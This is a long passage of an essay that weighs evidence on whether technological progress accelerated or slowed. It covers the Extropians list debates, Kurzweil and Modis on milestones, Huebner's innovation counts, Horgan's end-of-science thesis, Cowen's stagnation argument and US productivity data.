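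He rejected radical acceleration because a large increase in computing power sometimes changes very little that matters to people. He thought people underestimate what even simple-looking goals require, such as making a robot walk. He accepted Moore's law but did not expect it to bring extraordinary changes in lived experience. This is an objection to inferring rapid progress in general from rapid progress in chips, but it is weaker against Vinge, whose argument needed only one particular result from better computers.

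### No agreed unit

Blackford wrote his 2001 post in response to a demand for numbers. On 3 September, in *Re: technological accleration?*, Tim Maroney (2001) had challenged members of the Extropians list to produce quantitative evidence that the twentieth century was a time of unparalleled acceleration. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, referred him to Ray Kurzweil's website, which had many exponential graphs. Maroney objected that the most sweeping graphs lacked sources for their data and had vertical axes he could not interpret, and that the graph of life expectancy was a straight line. Other graphs tracked recent technologies such as online shopping or DNA sequencing, and he saw no reason why a steep curve for one of these should imply a social revolution.

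Maroney also asked for a control. Perhaps the miles that people travelled per year rose just as steeply in the first decades of the railways, or casualties per bowman-hour in the century after the invention of the longbow. If so, any successful young technology produces steep curves, and those of the 1990s were nothing special. I think this was the best point in the exchange, because a graph of one technology's rise cannot show acceleration unless earlier technologies rose more slowly.

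His view of recent history resembled Zubrin's. In almost forty years of life, he had seen only one invention, the personal computer, cause anything like a social revolution. He thought more socially important things had appeared in the seventy-five years before 1951 than in the fifty years after. But the earlier period was 50% longer, so it would have had more even if such things appeared at a constant rate.

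Sandberg agreed that Maroney was right to ask for evidence and suggested looking at aggregate values such as energy production per head or the efficiency of motors and generators. Blackford thought no such evidence could settle the matter, because nobody had agreed on a unit for the speed of technological change. He called insisting on one "premature reductionism" and thought people had to argue from history instead. Before the seventeenth century, he wrote, technology usually changed too slowly for most people to notice, and they thought of time as moving in cycles. By the nineteenth century they could see dramatic changes within a lifetime. Writers began to imagine technologically different futures, which gave rise to science fiction, while fantasy expressed a longing for a world without the ugliness of industry.

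That is good evidence of a change from almost nothing to a great deal. It would be much less useful for detecting a fall of a third in progress after 1965, which is roughly the kind of change the dispute with Zubrin was about.

Blackford did allow "crude surrogate measures", including the top speed of vehicles and the speed and power of communications. These two measures give different results for the late twentieth century. No crewed jet aircraft has officially beaten the speed record that an SR-71 set in 1976, while communication links have become many thousands of times faster. There is no agreed way to weight the measures to get a single answer. Economists use productivity as a single measure, but it tracks output rather than inventions.

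The lack of a unit makes it as difficult for Zubrin to prove a slowdown as for Kurzweil to prove an acceleration. Writers on both sides made their own unit by counting important events, and reached opposite results.

### Kurzweil's milestones

The first chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes graphs of major events from the origin of the universe to the internet. The intervals between events get shorter towards the present, which he took as evidence of acceleration. The data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, who objected to how Kurzweil used them.

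In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained that he had tried to collect fourteen independent lists of milestones but had not fully succeeded. One list came without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth, the average of thirteen of the others, and presented all fifteen as independent sources.

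The calculation has a more basic weakness than the data. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, described how he had pooled 302 milestones and grouped them into 28 clusters. He defined the importance of a milestone as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next one. Then he assumed that all 28 were about equally important. If *I* is that common importance and Δ*t* is the time to the next milestone, the change Δ*C* that a milestone introduces is

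Δ*C* = *I* / Δ*t*

With *I* set to 1, the last few milestones work out like this:

- The industrial and political revolutions, 223 years before 2000, come 123 years before the next milestone. Change: 1/123, or about 0.008.
- Modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane, together 100 years before 2000, come 50 years before the next. Change: 1/50, or 0.020.
- DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, together with the Second World War, the cold war and Sputnik, 50 years before 2000, come 45 years before the internet and the human genome. Change: 1/45, or about 0.022.

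The result rises because the gaps between milestones get shorter, and nobody has measured how much anything changed. The grouping also matters, because most of the early twentieth-century technologies that impressed Zubrin share a single milestone here. If modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane were counted separately, at five-year intervals, the formula would give a change of 1/5, or 0.2, for each of the first four. That is about nine times the figure for the 1950 milestone, so the same history would show a dramatic slowdown.

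Modis fitted two curves to his series. An exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. A logistic curve, which rises like an exponential at first and then levels off, put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. The exponential forecast has failed. The artificial intelligence of the 2020s might count as a milestone, which would be early for the logistic curve, but the exponential curve predicted one every six days by 2022. The failure is evidence against extrapolating these data rather than against Kurzweil's own date of 2045. Modis noted that the uncertainty in the fitted date could easily exceed twenty years.

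He had a general reason for preferring S-curves, which is that growth in nature always meets a limit. A logistic curve with ceiling *M*, steepness *α* and midpoint *t*₀ has the equation

*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*α*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Long before its midpoint, the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential *M*e^(*α*(*t* − *t*₀)). The exponential is only 15 per cent higher when the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. So data can look exponential for a long time even if the limit is not very far away. Modis assumed that people could no longer confuse the two curves once they differed by 15 per cent, and concluded that a trend just beginning to depart from an exponential has about a sevenfold increase left.

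But even if the S-curve describes growth well in general, it may be a poor guide to a particular case, because the ceiling is hard to estimate. In the same chapter, Modis repeated his 2005 estimate that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, and that use outside the US and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent for about a decade before eventually growing further. More than nine in ten Americans now use the internet, as do most people in the rest of the world.

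In an afterthought, Modis wondered whether the acceleration was real. Somebody had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would know what either was. People remember more events from the recent past than from the distant past, and he thought this alone could explain why milestones crowd together towards the present.

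### Huebner's count of innovations per person

Huebner, who worked at a US Navy weapons centre in China Lake, California, had long noticed that promised advances were arriving late. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he used the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages listed in a chronology of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He defined the rate of innovation as the number of events per year divided by the world's population.

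He reasoned that if technology has no limit, this rate should keep rising, since each generation has more to build on. If there is a limit, the rate should follow a bell curve, with its peak about halfway there. Because a larger population would reach the limit sooner, he made the bell curve higher and narrower as population grows:

*r* = *k*₁*P*^(*k*₂) exp{−*k*₃[*P*^(*k*₂)(*t* − *μ*)]²}

Here *r* is the number of events per year per billion people, *P* is world population in billions and *t* is the year. The best fit to the data from 1453 to 2003 had *k*₁ = 15.11, *k*₂ = 0.3078, *k*₃ = 0.00001732 and *μ* = 1832. This curve peaks in 1873 and falls below the highest rate of the Dark Ages, three events per year per billion people, in 2024. Huebner used the area under the curve to estimate that humanity had reached 85 per cent of the economic limit of technology by 2004 and would reach 95 per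 cent in 2038.

These numbers are per person, which makes them sound more alarming than they are. Multiplying the fitted rate by world population gives about 21 events in 1873, about 41 in 1980 and about 36 in 2000. If every event counts equally, technology as a whole was improving nearly twice as fast in 1980 as in Huebner's peak year. Even three events per billion people came to about 24 a year in 2024. In his count, innovations per person have fallen since 1873, but the overall rate of progress began to fall only around 1980. That is later than Zubrin thought, and far less dramatic than a return to the Dark Ages. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, and told Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that he was not predicting another dark age.

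The 85 per cent figure is even weaker, because it depends on the bell curve continuing as fitted and so assumes the limit it is supposed to locate.

Dividing by world population creates another problem. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, objected that the people who produce innovations were a declining share of humanity. Suppose all the world's inventors live in a country whose population stays at 100 million while the rest of the world grows from 200 million to 900 million. Innovations per person worldwide fall by 70 per cent, even though no inventor has become less productive. Huebner saw this problem and used American patents to avoid it. Patents to US residents per head of the US population peaked in 1916, fell, and rose again in the 1990s.

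According to *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005), John Smart, the president of a foundation that studies accelerating change, found that newer figures brought patents per head back to 95 per cent of their peak. The rate has since risen well past that peak. In 2019 US residents received roughly 500 patents per million people, compared with fewer than 400 at the old peak. The bell curve in Huebner's patent data has disappeared, but this may be due as much to legal practice as to invention. Patent law changed a great deal over the period, and a company today may file dozens of patents on one device.

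Smart also thought that innovation was becoming invisible as computers did more of the work. A modern car, for example, depends on a huge amount of computation in its design and manufacture that nobody lists as an invention. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross had made a similar argument on the Extropians list in 1998. Huebner was not persuaded, and told Adler that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, "then it is probably a minor event". His reply overlooks that many minor improvements can add up to a big one. Still, an innovation that no one can notice or measure cannot be evidence that progress is speeding up.

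Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary and said that arbitrary measures could not give meaningful results. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Kurzweil's own milestones. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, Woodley compared Huebner's figures with those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* in 2012 and found a correlation of 0.865, so the decline was not just a quirk of one chronology. Still, historians who share the same ideas of what is important could agree with each other and undercount recent work.

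Eric Drexler, who had helped start nanotechnology, suggested to Adler that people track capabilities such as transport speed, data bandwidth and the cost of computation. He said some of these had followed exponential trends and some had not. This is the same approach as Blackford's surrogate measures, and it reliably measures progress in each technology but not in technology as a whole.

Later attempts at a general count had similar problems. *Inventive processes in nature*, published in *Earth Perspectives*, graphs innovations per billion people. The first seven points come from a timeline of historic inventions, while the last two come from patents, on the assumption that 2 per cent of applications lead to any real use. Assuming 4 per cent would double the last two points, which matter most for judging whether invention has recently slowed.

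A much larger study appeared in *Nature* in 2023. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* reports that it covered 3.9 million patents and 45 million papers since the Second World War and found a drop in innovation of at least 90 per cent. The researchers measured how far a work displaced earlier work by checking whether later authors cited it without also citing its predecessors. The average fell steeply, but the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so here, as with Huebner's events, a falling average did not mean a falling total.

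Huebner was less certain why the rate of innovation had declined than that it had. He preferred the explanation that technology resembles a tree whose trunk and main branches people have already found, leaving them to fill in the twigs. But he also considered that people might be reaching the limits of the human brain. In that case, he wrote, artificial intelligence or a highly intelligent, genetically engineered organism might raise the rate again. Vinge had proposed much the same remedies twelve years earlier.

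## Daily life and basic science: the 1998 Extropians exchange

The open discussion of Vinge's idea ended on 20 September 1998, but members of the Extropians list kept arguing about it. John K. Clark was firmly on the side of the singularity. In a message that Hanson quoted on 21 September, Clark wrote that a breakthrough in nanotechnology alone could bring one about in days, perhaps hours. The next day Hanson accused him of ignoring requests to defend his claim that the world would change beyond recognition within a twenty-year period.

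On 26 September Clark changed tack. In *Is Change slowing down?* (1998) he set out the case he would make if he were arguing Hanson's side. He still expected a singularity, and he invited people to attack the argument. (Hanson answered that he had never ruled a singularity out, and only thought its supporters had not made a coherent case for it.)

### Clark's two claims

Clark's first claim was that daily life had changed more between 1899 and 1949 than between 1949 and 1999, even in technologically advanced places. By 1949, he wrote, nearly every home had electricity, running water and a telephone. People could watch colour films with sound, listen to the radio or watch television at home, fly, drive thousands of miles in their own cars, and take antibiotics. He added that they could also worry about nuclear bombs, "a privilege their parents did not have". Clark liked the internet but didn't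 think it matched these earlier changes.

Rough American figures support part of this:

| | About 1900 | About 1950 | About 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 47 years | 68 years | 77 years |
| Homes with electricity | A few per cent | 94% | Nearly all |
| Households with a telephone | About 5% | 62% | Over 90% |
| Households with a car | Almost none | About 60% | 90% |
| Households with a television | None | 9% | 98% |
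| Airline trips per person per year | None | About 0.1 | About 2.4 |
| Households with a computer | None | None | 51% |

Electricity and the car mostly came in Clark's first half-century, and life expectancy also rose more in that period, by 21 years compared with 9 in the second. But more than a third of households had no telephone in 1950, and about as many lacked complete plumbing. Television and air travel existed in 1949 but became common only later. Clark credited them to the years when they first appeared, much as Zubrin had done with computers.

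The smaller gain in life expectancy after 1950 may reflect a harder problem rather than less inventive doctors. Life expectancy was 47 in 1900 largely because so many children died. By 1950 most of those deaths had stopped, and further gains had to come among older people, whose diseases are harder to treat. Even so, Clark was writing about how much life had changed, and it still changed more in the first half-century.

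His second claim was about basic science. He admitted that computers had hardly affected the average person in 1949, but Alan Turing, von Neumann, Claude Shannon and others had already discovered many of the principles, and the transistor was about a year old. In physics, he thought nobody after 1949 had found anything as important as quantum physics, general relativity or nuclear fission. In his view, biology was the only field in which people knew enormously more, and the cures it had produced were disappointing.

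Clark's ranking is hard to fault in physics, where the main achievement of the later period, the standard model, is built on quantum theory. He was less fair to the other sciences. In the 1960s, geologists worked out that the continents ride on moving plates, and astronomers detected the radiation left over from the big bang. Not everyone would have measured science by its greatest discoveries, either. Bostrom (1997) wrote in *Predictions from Philosophy?* that scientific knowledge had doubled every 10 to 20 years since the Second World War, which would multiply it by roughly 6 to 32 over fifty years. Clark could have accepted this figure without changing his mind, because knowledge could grow that much without another discovery as important as quantum mechanics.

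His complaint about cures was old. The biologist David Baltimore had conceded in *Limiting science* (1978) that basic research in biology had yet to make much difference to human disease. By 1998 this was becoming less true. Diabetics had been injecting human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria since 1982, and new drug combinations had cut American AIDS deaths by almost half in 1997.

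### Few inventions, many connections

Paul Hughes replied the same day, agreeing with nearly all of Clark's points and adding a disappointment of his own. As a boy in the 1970s he had read so much about space colonies that he expected to help build one, and this influenced his decision to study engineering and physics. He ended up in neither field, and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 hastened that decision.

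But Hughes did not think change was slowing down. He wrote that few new "agents" had appeared since 1949, but the interactions between them had changed massively. To him, a single television or computer mattered less than there being hundreds of millions of them, with the computers now connecting to each other. Young people saw more of the world's cultures in an afternoon of television than their grandparents had in a decade.

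A network of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Growing from a thousand people to ten thousand therefore raises the number of pairs about a hundredfold, from 499,500 to almost 50 million. This means interaction can accelerate for years as an old invention spreads, even if nobody invents anything new. The effect is limited because most pairs will never communicate, and the growth stops once everybody has joined.

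Hughes's examples are less convincing than his mechanism. He thought Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area had become so cosmopolitan that they seemed like a different planet from twenty years earlier. Yet immigrants made up about 11 per cent of the American population in 2000 and nearly 14 per cent in 1900, so such a mix of nationalities was hardly new. He also expected nation states to wither away as better-organised groups replaced them, a change comparable only to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But the United Nations has grown from 185 members when he wrote this to 193 now.

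He also conceded that the faster exchange of ideas had not yet produced fundamental advances in science or technology. Most of Clark's argument therefore holds, since Hughes had described the spread of pre-1949 inventions and its social effects.

### Inventions that people don't notice

Hughes had agreed that no single invention since 1949 was as transformative as the earlier ones. Stross asked what counted as a single invention. He pointed out that the aeroplane combined light and powerful petrol engines with Otto Lilienthal's work on aerodynamics, new controls and horizontal stabilisers. He thought people were still producing at least as many transformative inventions as eighty years earlier, but these now ended up inside existing products. An engine management system, for example, makes a car work better without creating a visibly new kind of machine. Blackford later objected to Zubrin's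 taste for visible technology on similar grounds.

Stross was right about the hidden inventions, but he needed to show that they had become more common. He said himself that the early aeroplane was full of them. Road deaths are one way to check, because they reflect many small improvements to cars, as well as better roads and stricter laws. For every 100 million miles that Americans drove, more than 20 people died in the early 1920s, about 7 in 1949 and about 1.5 in 1999. Driving became much safer after 1949, but the death rate had fallen faster before then.

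Stross also thought that a whole field could develop unnoticed. He cited a documentary by Robert X. Cringely, which claimed that the first two nodes of the internet's precursor exchanged data seven minutes after Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. The first message between two sites was actually sent on 29 October 1969, more than three months after the landing, but Stross's point doesn't depend on the exact timing. Before 1986, he wrote, anyone would have said that space travel had made more obvious progress than computer networking. By 1998, people were using the internet as routinely as they had once read newspapers, and most of them thought it dated from 1994.

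The most important technology of a period may be one that few people have heard of, which is a good reason not to declare a slowdown too quickly. But one could say the same in any year, so this doesn't rule out a slowdown. Stross suggested that cheap spaceflight might be the next surprise and imagined a reusable rocket called Roton becoming a massive commercial success by 2005. Roton's test vehicle made three short flights in 1999, and its developer soon ran out of money. Another company first landed an orbital rocket booster for reuse in 2015, so Stross had picked a promising field but was too optimistic about the date.

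Inventions are especially easy to overlook when they are software. Max M. Rasmussen, who worked in new media in Denmark, thought computers made inventing look almost too easy. He asked the list to imagine the internet if every function had needed its own hardware, with one box for browsing, another for mail and another for playing music. Each box would have looked like an invention, but as programs they arrived in upgrades and downloads that nobody noticed. The videotelephone, which finally caught on later as software, fits this well. Rasmussen also claimed that one small program could mean more than any of the old hardware inventions. A few programs may come close, but he gave no example as important as electricity or antibiotics.

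Zeb Haradon doubted that anyone could make the comparison. He wrote that to know whether people had felt more change before 1949, you would need surveys from 1949 to compare with new ones, because people get used to things too quickly for memory to be reliable. The internet had amazed him at first, but he no longer gasped every time he logged on. In fifty years, he expected to use a machine at home to make a pair of shoes for 25 cents and think nothing of it, because it would be the fifth time he had used the machine that day.

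Haradon's objection applies to anyone who relies on a feeling that the world is speeding up or slowing down, including Vinge, who had the impression that ideas were spreading faster. It is weaker against Clark, because if familiarity makes people undervalue inventions, it should affect electric light even more than the internet, and Clark still put electricity first. Daily life can also be compared without relying on feelings, since records of plumbing, travel and deaths exist for both periods, though they can't show which changes mattered most to the people who lived through them.

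### Stent's golden age

Clark thought the great discoveries had become rarer. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent had gone further in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) and said they had run out. Stent's view of the past was closer to Vinge's than to Zubrin's, because he thought progress had been accelerating for thousands of years. He held that people had formed the idea of progress only about two centuries earlier, once changes became fast enough to notice within a lifetime. But he thought progress must have an upper limit and expected society to reach it within decades.

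Richard Dickerson and Max Delbrück, two Caltech professors, reviewed Stent's book side by side in 1970 and reported that he gave different reasons for different sciences. Chemistry and biology had finite subjects and would soon have no deep problems left. Physics was open-ended, but experiments were becoming too expensive, and it was less and less clear what physicists were trying to find out. Mathematics was also open-ended, but evolution might not have equipped the human brain for the problems that remained. Stent saw three great open questions in biology: how an embryo's cells become different from one another, how life began, and how the brain works. He expected biologists to answer the first two, but suspected that a brain might be unable to explain itself.

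Stent also thought people would stop wanting progress. A child who grows up in insecurity learns to seek power over the world, which Stent called the Faustian character. Progress makes life secure, and secure parents raise children with less of this drive, so progress weakens the drive that produces it. Stent saw the beatniks and hippies around him in Berkeley as the first sign. In the golden age to come, a few remaining Faustians would keep the machinery running while everyone else lived at leisure, much as he pictured life in Polynesia.

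Delbrück called the book bold and important, though he noticed that Stent took the Berkeley scene to represent student unrest worldwide. Dickerson was more critical, complaining that Stent wanted it "both ways" by claiming that chemistry and biology were at a dead end because their subject matter was finite, and physics because its subject matter was infinite. These claims don't necessarily conflict, since researchers can finish one field and find another too difficult. But Stent then needed separate evidence for each, and he could not infer the future of physics from a few successes in molecular biology.

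Dickerson's better objection was an analogy with the invention of farming, around 9000 BC. He imagined a scholar of hunting who sees people penning up animals and sowing seeds, and laments that the heroic will to hunt is dying out. The scholar could not have foreseen that surplus food would free some people to become craftsmen, or that cities and writing would follow. Dickerson thought Stent was making the same mistake about what people would do with their new security.

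This is good evidence against an end to all progress. But Dickerson also wrote that most people's lives changed little in the ten thousand years after farming began, and that farmers domesticated relatively few new species in that time. Someone who believes in stagnation could accept this example, since the burst of invention led to ten thousand years of nearly the same farm technology.

Hippies did not come to dominate society, and research kept growing, so Stent's psychological argument has held up poorly so far. That leaves his claim that scientists would run out of deep questions they could answer.

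### Horgan's end of science

John Horgan, a writer at *Scientific American*, took up that claim. According to Salon (1996), reading Stent made him fear that the great era of discovery was over. He interviewed about 45 prominent scientists and published *The End of Science* in 1996.

Horgan thought the main obstacle to further discovery was past success. In *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997) he argued roughly as follows:

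1. Scientists have mapped physical reality from quarks to galaxies, and have a history of the universe from the big bang to human beings.
2. The map and the history are essentially true, so they will last.
3. Most questions that scientists can still answer are about details, such as which chromosome carries the gene for cystic fibrosis.
4. The deep questions that remain, such as why there is a universe at all, are beyond the reach of any experiment.
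5. Therefore science will probably bring no more revolutions like evolution or quantum mechanics.

Horgan called work on the unanswerable questions "ironic science" because, like literary criticism, it offers interesting opinions but does not converge on the truth. His favourite example was superstring theory, in which all matter consists of tiny strings vibrating in ten or more dimensions. He wrote that an accelerator able to detect these strings would have to be a thousand light years in circumference.

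The usual reply was that people had thought the same a hundred years earlier, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. In *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?* Horgan answered that physicists in the 1890s had not thought this and were still debating whether atoms existed. He added that a few centuries of rapid discovery gave no reason to expect such discovery to continue forever. In an essay adapted from the book, he wrote that a discovery can be made only once, since nobody can find the structure of DNA a second time.

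This is a fair reply to anyone who treats rapid discovery as a law of nature, and equally to anyone who extends a curve of technological progress into the future. But an argument that discovery must end some day doesn't establish when. Horgan's case for the timing depended on his claims about which questions remained and which of them science could answer.

Many eminent scientists disagreed with Horgan. In the paperback, quoted in Evangelicals Now (1998), he noted that his critics included President Clinton's science adviser, the head of NASA and a dozen or so Nobel laureates. According to Horgan's *The Final Frontier*, the physicist David Lee said at the Nobel banquet in December 1996 that reports of science's death were greatly exaggerated. A month earlier, a panel at the New York Academy of Sciences had criticised Horgan. In *Was I Wrong about "The End of Science"?* he reported that Stephen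 Jay Gould called his thesis "ridiculous". The string theorist Edward Witten said the next 35 years would be one of the greatest periods in theoretical physics.

Most of those 35 years have passed without experimental evidence for superstrings, so Horgan has done better than Witten so far. In *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against "consilience"* (2021), the biologist Jerry Coyne listed the Higgs boson, dark matter and dark energy as things people had learned since Horgan's book. But the discovery of the Higgs in 2012 confirmed a prediction from 1964, and astronomers already had strong evidence for dark matter in the 1980s. Dark energy is the strongest of the three examples. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and one of them published its paper in the same month as Clark's post. Horgan admitted that this discovery came closest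 to proving him wrong, though nobody yet knows what causes the acceleration.

Whether an advance counts as a revolution depends on who is judging. The chemist Jay Labinger saw this problem early. His *Review of "The End of Science"* pointed out that Horgan had combined three claims: that scientists had solved the big problems, that they were asking questions nobody could answer, and that society would no longer pay for ever more expensive experiments. The second and third are predictions, but Labinger called the first a value judgment. Horgan considered quarks much less surprising than quantum mechanics because they merely extended it, and this ranking seemed arbitrary to Labinger. He also calculated that Horgan's interviewees were just under 65 on average, and wondered whether younger scientists would have been so gloomy.

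Horgan later defined a theory as fundamental in proportion to how widely it applies in space and time. Quantum mechanics and general relativity apply everywhere, as far as anyone knows, so by this standard no new theory can be more fundamental. Biology ranks lower because it applies to only one planet. In Horgan's view, even the discovery of the double helix merely showed how heredity works at the molecular level. The entomologist Thomas Eisner told Horgan that he had mistaken science for a search for universal truths. Discoveries about honeybee dances and bat echolocation concern only a few species, but Eisner thought such work would sustain biology for generations.

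### Running out of laws, running out of uses

Even if Horgan was right about the laws, technology could still improve for a very long time, because engineers need new uses for laws more often than new laws. Horgan wrote that transistors and lasers confirm quantum mechanics rather than challenge it. The physics that governs a computer chip was largely in place by 1949, and in the next fifty years engineers made computers many millions of times more powerful.

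Horgan's critics often compared this to chess. The rules fit on a page, but after one move by each player there are 400 possible positions, and Shannon estimated the number of possible games at about 10¹²⁰. Similarly, a short list of physical laws may allow an almost endless variety of materials, organisms and machines. Horgan granted that this argument had "some validity" and that it was hard to know where applied science might end. He mentioned Dolly, the sheep that researchers had cloned from an adult cell, which many scientists had thought impossible.

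The chess comparison shows that there are many possibilities, but most possible chess games are terrible. Horgan's second defence was that technology can slow down while trillions of devices remain untried, if the useful ones become harder to find. In 1996 he had written that applied science would continue for a long time and perhaps even produce fusion reactors. By 1997 he thought its limits were becoming apparent too, citing fusion, ageing and cancer. Physicists had understood fusion well enough to build a hydrogen bomb, but after fifty more years of research even the most optimistic expected to need another fifty to build an economical power station. American death rates from cancer had stayed about the same for half a century.

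Cancer turned out to be a poor example, since the age-adjusted American death rate had peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and partly because treatments have improved. Fusion has held up much better, because it shows that knowing the physical laws does not guarantee a useful machine. Engineers can also make enormous progress without new laws, as they have with computers.

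New discoveries may also differ in how easily people can use them. A reader of The Roots of Progress suggested that physicists could apply electricity, X-rays and radio to real problems outside the laboratory, but not the top quark or gravitational waves. If so, a slowdown in useful physics could have begun even while physicists were making great discoveries. The slowdown would take decades to show up in products, because engineers would still be applying discoveries from the early twentieth century.

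### Grandmothers and the great stagnation

Ten years after Clark's post, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann applied the comparison to his own family, writing in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Nordmann, born in 1956, considered information technology and the birth-control pill the main advances of his own lifetime. He wrote that men had also walked on the Moon, but "with little to come of it".

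Nordmann wanted to refute the singularity, and Clark had only been playing devil's advocate, but they made the comparison in much the same way. Nordmann's version is also flawed because it compares the new things his grandmother saw in about eighty years with those he had seen in only fifty-two.

Nordmann summed up his grandmother's advantage in one statistic, an 80 per cent fall in child mortality in industrialised countries. The same measure is less clear for his own lifetime. In Germany, where he lived, more than 20 of every 100 babies died in their first year in the 1880s, about 4 in the mid-1950s, and fewer than 1 in 200 by 2008. The proportional fall since his birth was about 90 per cent, slightly more than in his grandmother's lifetime, but her generation saw far more lives saved because far more children had been dying. Nordmann also wrongly claimed that deaths from stroke continued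 practically unabated. The age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had fallen by about three-quarters since the 1950s.

Readers sent in lists of their own. One said he had agreed with Nordmann at first, then proved himself wrong as he thought of more and more items, including container shipping, cash machines, satellite navigation, MRI scans and nearly painless dentistry. Another joked that the magazine's illustration had a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. The first reader's list shows that life had kept improving, which Nordmann had not denied. The second reader made the better objection, because comparing inventions requires someone to judge how important each one is.

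*What Singularity?*, from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, nevertheless accepted Nordmann's point about daily life, arguing that an American family of the 1950s was essentially as comfortable as one today. It blamed campaigners against visible technologies such as nuclear power, and claimed that basic science had kept advancing. On this view, a more adventurous society could turn a store of unused knowledge into huge advances almost overnight. This is nearly the opposite of Horgan's position. But the evidence was careless. Two of its three examples of scientific progress in Nordmann's lifetime were a workable quantum electrodynamics, which physicists had by 1949, and a map of the human brain, which nobody had completed.

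The economist Paul Krugman also told a science-fiction convention that change was slowing down, according to io9's *Krugman Explains Why Progress Is Slowing Down*. He held a public conversation with Stross there. The economics website Econlib later published another grandmother comparison, about a woman who was born in Wisconsin in 1890 and died the week of the first Moon landing. Her grandchild, nearly 60, had grown up with almost everything in use today except the internet and mobile phones.

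The best-known version is the economist Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011). In a passage quoted by The Roots of Progress, Cowen wrote that apart from "the seemingly magical internet", material life was not so different from 1953. People still drove cars, used refrigerators and turned on the lights. He accepted that life was better and people owned more, but thought the pace of change had slowed over two or three generations. Clark's first claim is the same, except that its starting date differs by four years.

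Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, did not believe the stagnation argument at first. The investment firm run by Cowen's ally Peter Thiel had complained that it wanted flying cars and got Twitter. Crawford thought that a "supercomputer in everyone's pocket", connected to everyone else and to the world's knowledge, didn't sound so bad. After looking at the evidence systematically, he came to believe that progress in the United States had slowed since its peak between the late nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, though it had not stopped and was not slow by pre-industrial standards.

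Besides the productivity figures, he cited American energy use per person, which rose for more than a century and then levelled off around 1970. He doubted that efficiency could explain the whole change, because it had improved before 1970 too. He also compared 1975–2025 with 1875–1925. The recent period had a revolution in information technology, with the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. The earlier period had five revolutions: the telephone and radio, electric power, the internal combustion engine with the car and the aeroplane, synthetic plastics and fertilisers, and the germ theory of disease. He argued that even if computers were a bigger advance than the telephone and radio, one or two revolutions could not equal five.

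This improves on the grandmother comparisons because the periods are the same length and Crawford compares whole fields, rather than the internet alone against everything else. But he is too hard on the recent period. He wrote that it had not ended any major disease as smallpox had been ended, but the last natural case of smallpox was in 1977. He also found no new source of power to replace the engine or motor, but he left out solar panels, which cost more than a hundred times as much in 1975 as they do now. Genetic engineering should count too. Adding biotechnology and solar power would give the recent period about three revolutions to the earlier period's five, which still favours Crawford's conclusion but makes the gap much smaller.

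Around the time of his book, Cowen predicted that the slowdown would end within twenty years, or by about 2031.

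## What the productivity figures showed

Economists can check Cowen's forecast using productivity, a single number for the whole economy, without having to decide whether the contraceptive pill matters more than the aeroplane. American productivity figures go back to 1947, so they cover the years before and after the supposed slowdown.

### Labour productivity and what is left over

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates this by dividing an index of real (inflation-adjusted) output by an index of hours. Its best-known series covers nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76 per cent of GDP in 2025, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

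Higher output per hour doesn't always mean better technology. If a warehouse buys a second forklift of the same old design, its workers will shift more boxes per hour, though nobody has invented anything. Economists use total factor productivity to remove this effect. They take the growth of output and subtract the part that comes from extra capital and labour:

g_A = g_Y − αg_K − (1 − α)g_L

Here g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, α is capital's share of total costs, and g_A is the growth of total factor productivity.

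In 2025, for example, output grew by 2.6 per cent, capital by 2.7 per cent and labour by 1.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital's share works out at about 0.38, so extra capital accounts for 0.38 × 2.7, or about 1.0 points of growth, and extra labour for 0.62 × 1.1, or about 0.7 points. That leaves 0.9 points, though the Bureau gets 0.8 from unrounded figures. About a third of that year's growth therefore came from something other than more equipment and more work.

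Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, introduced this method in 1957. The leftover term includes better technology, but also better management, economies of scale, workers moving to more efficient firms, and any errors in the other three numbers. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". It can fall in a recession because factories run below capacity, even if technology has not gotten worse.

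### A drop, a revival and another drop

| Period | Growth of US labour productivity, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7 |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8 |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |

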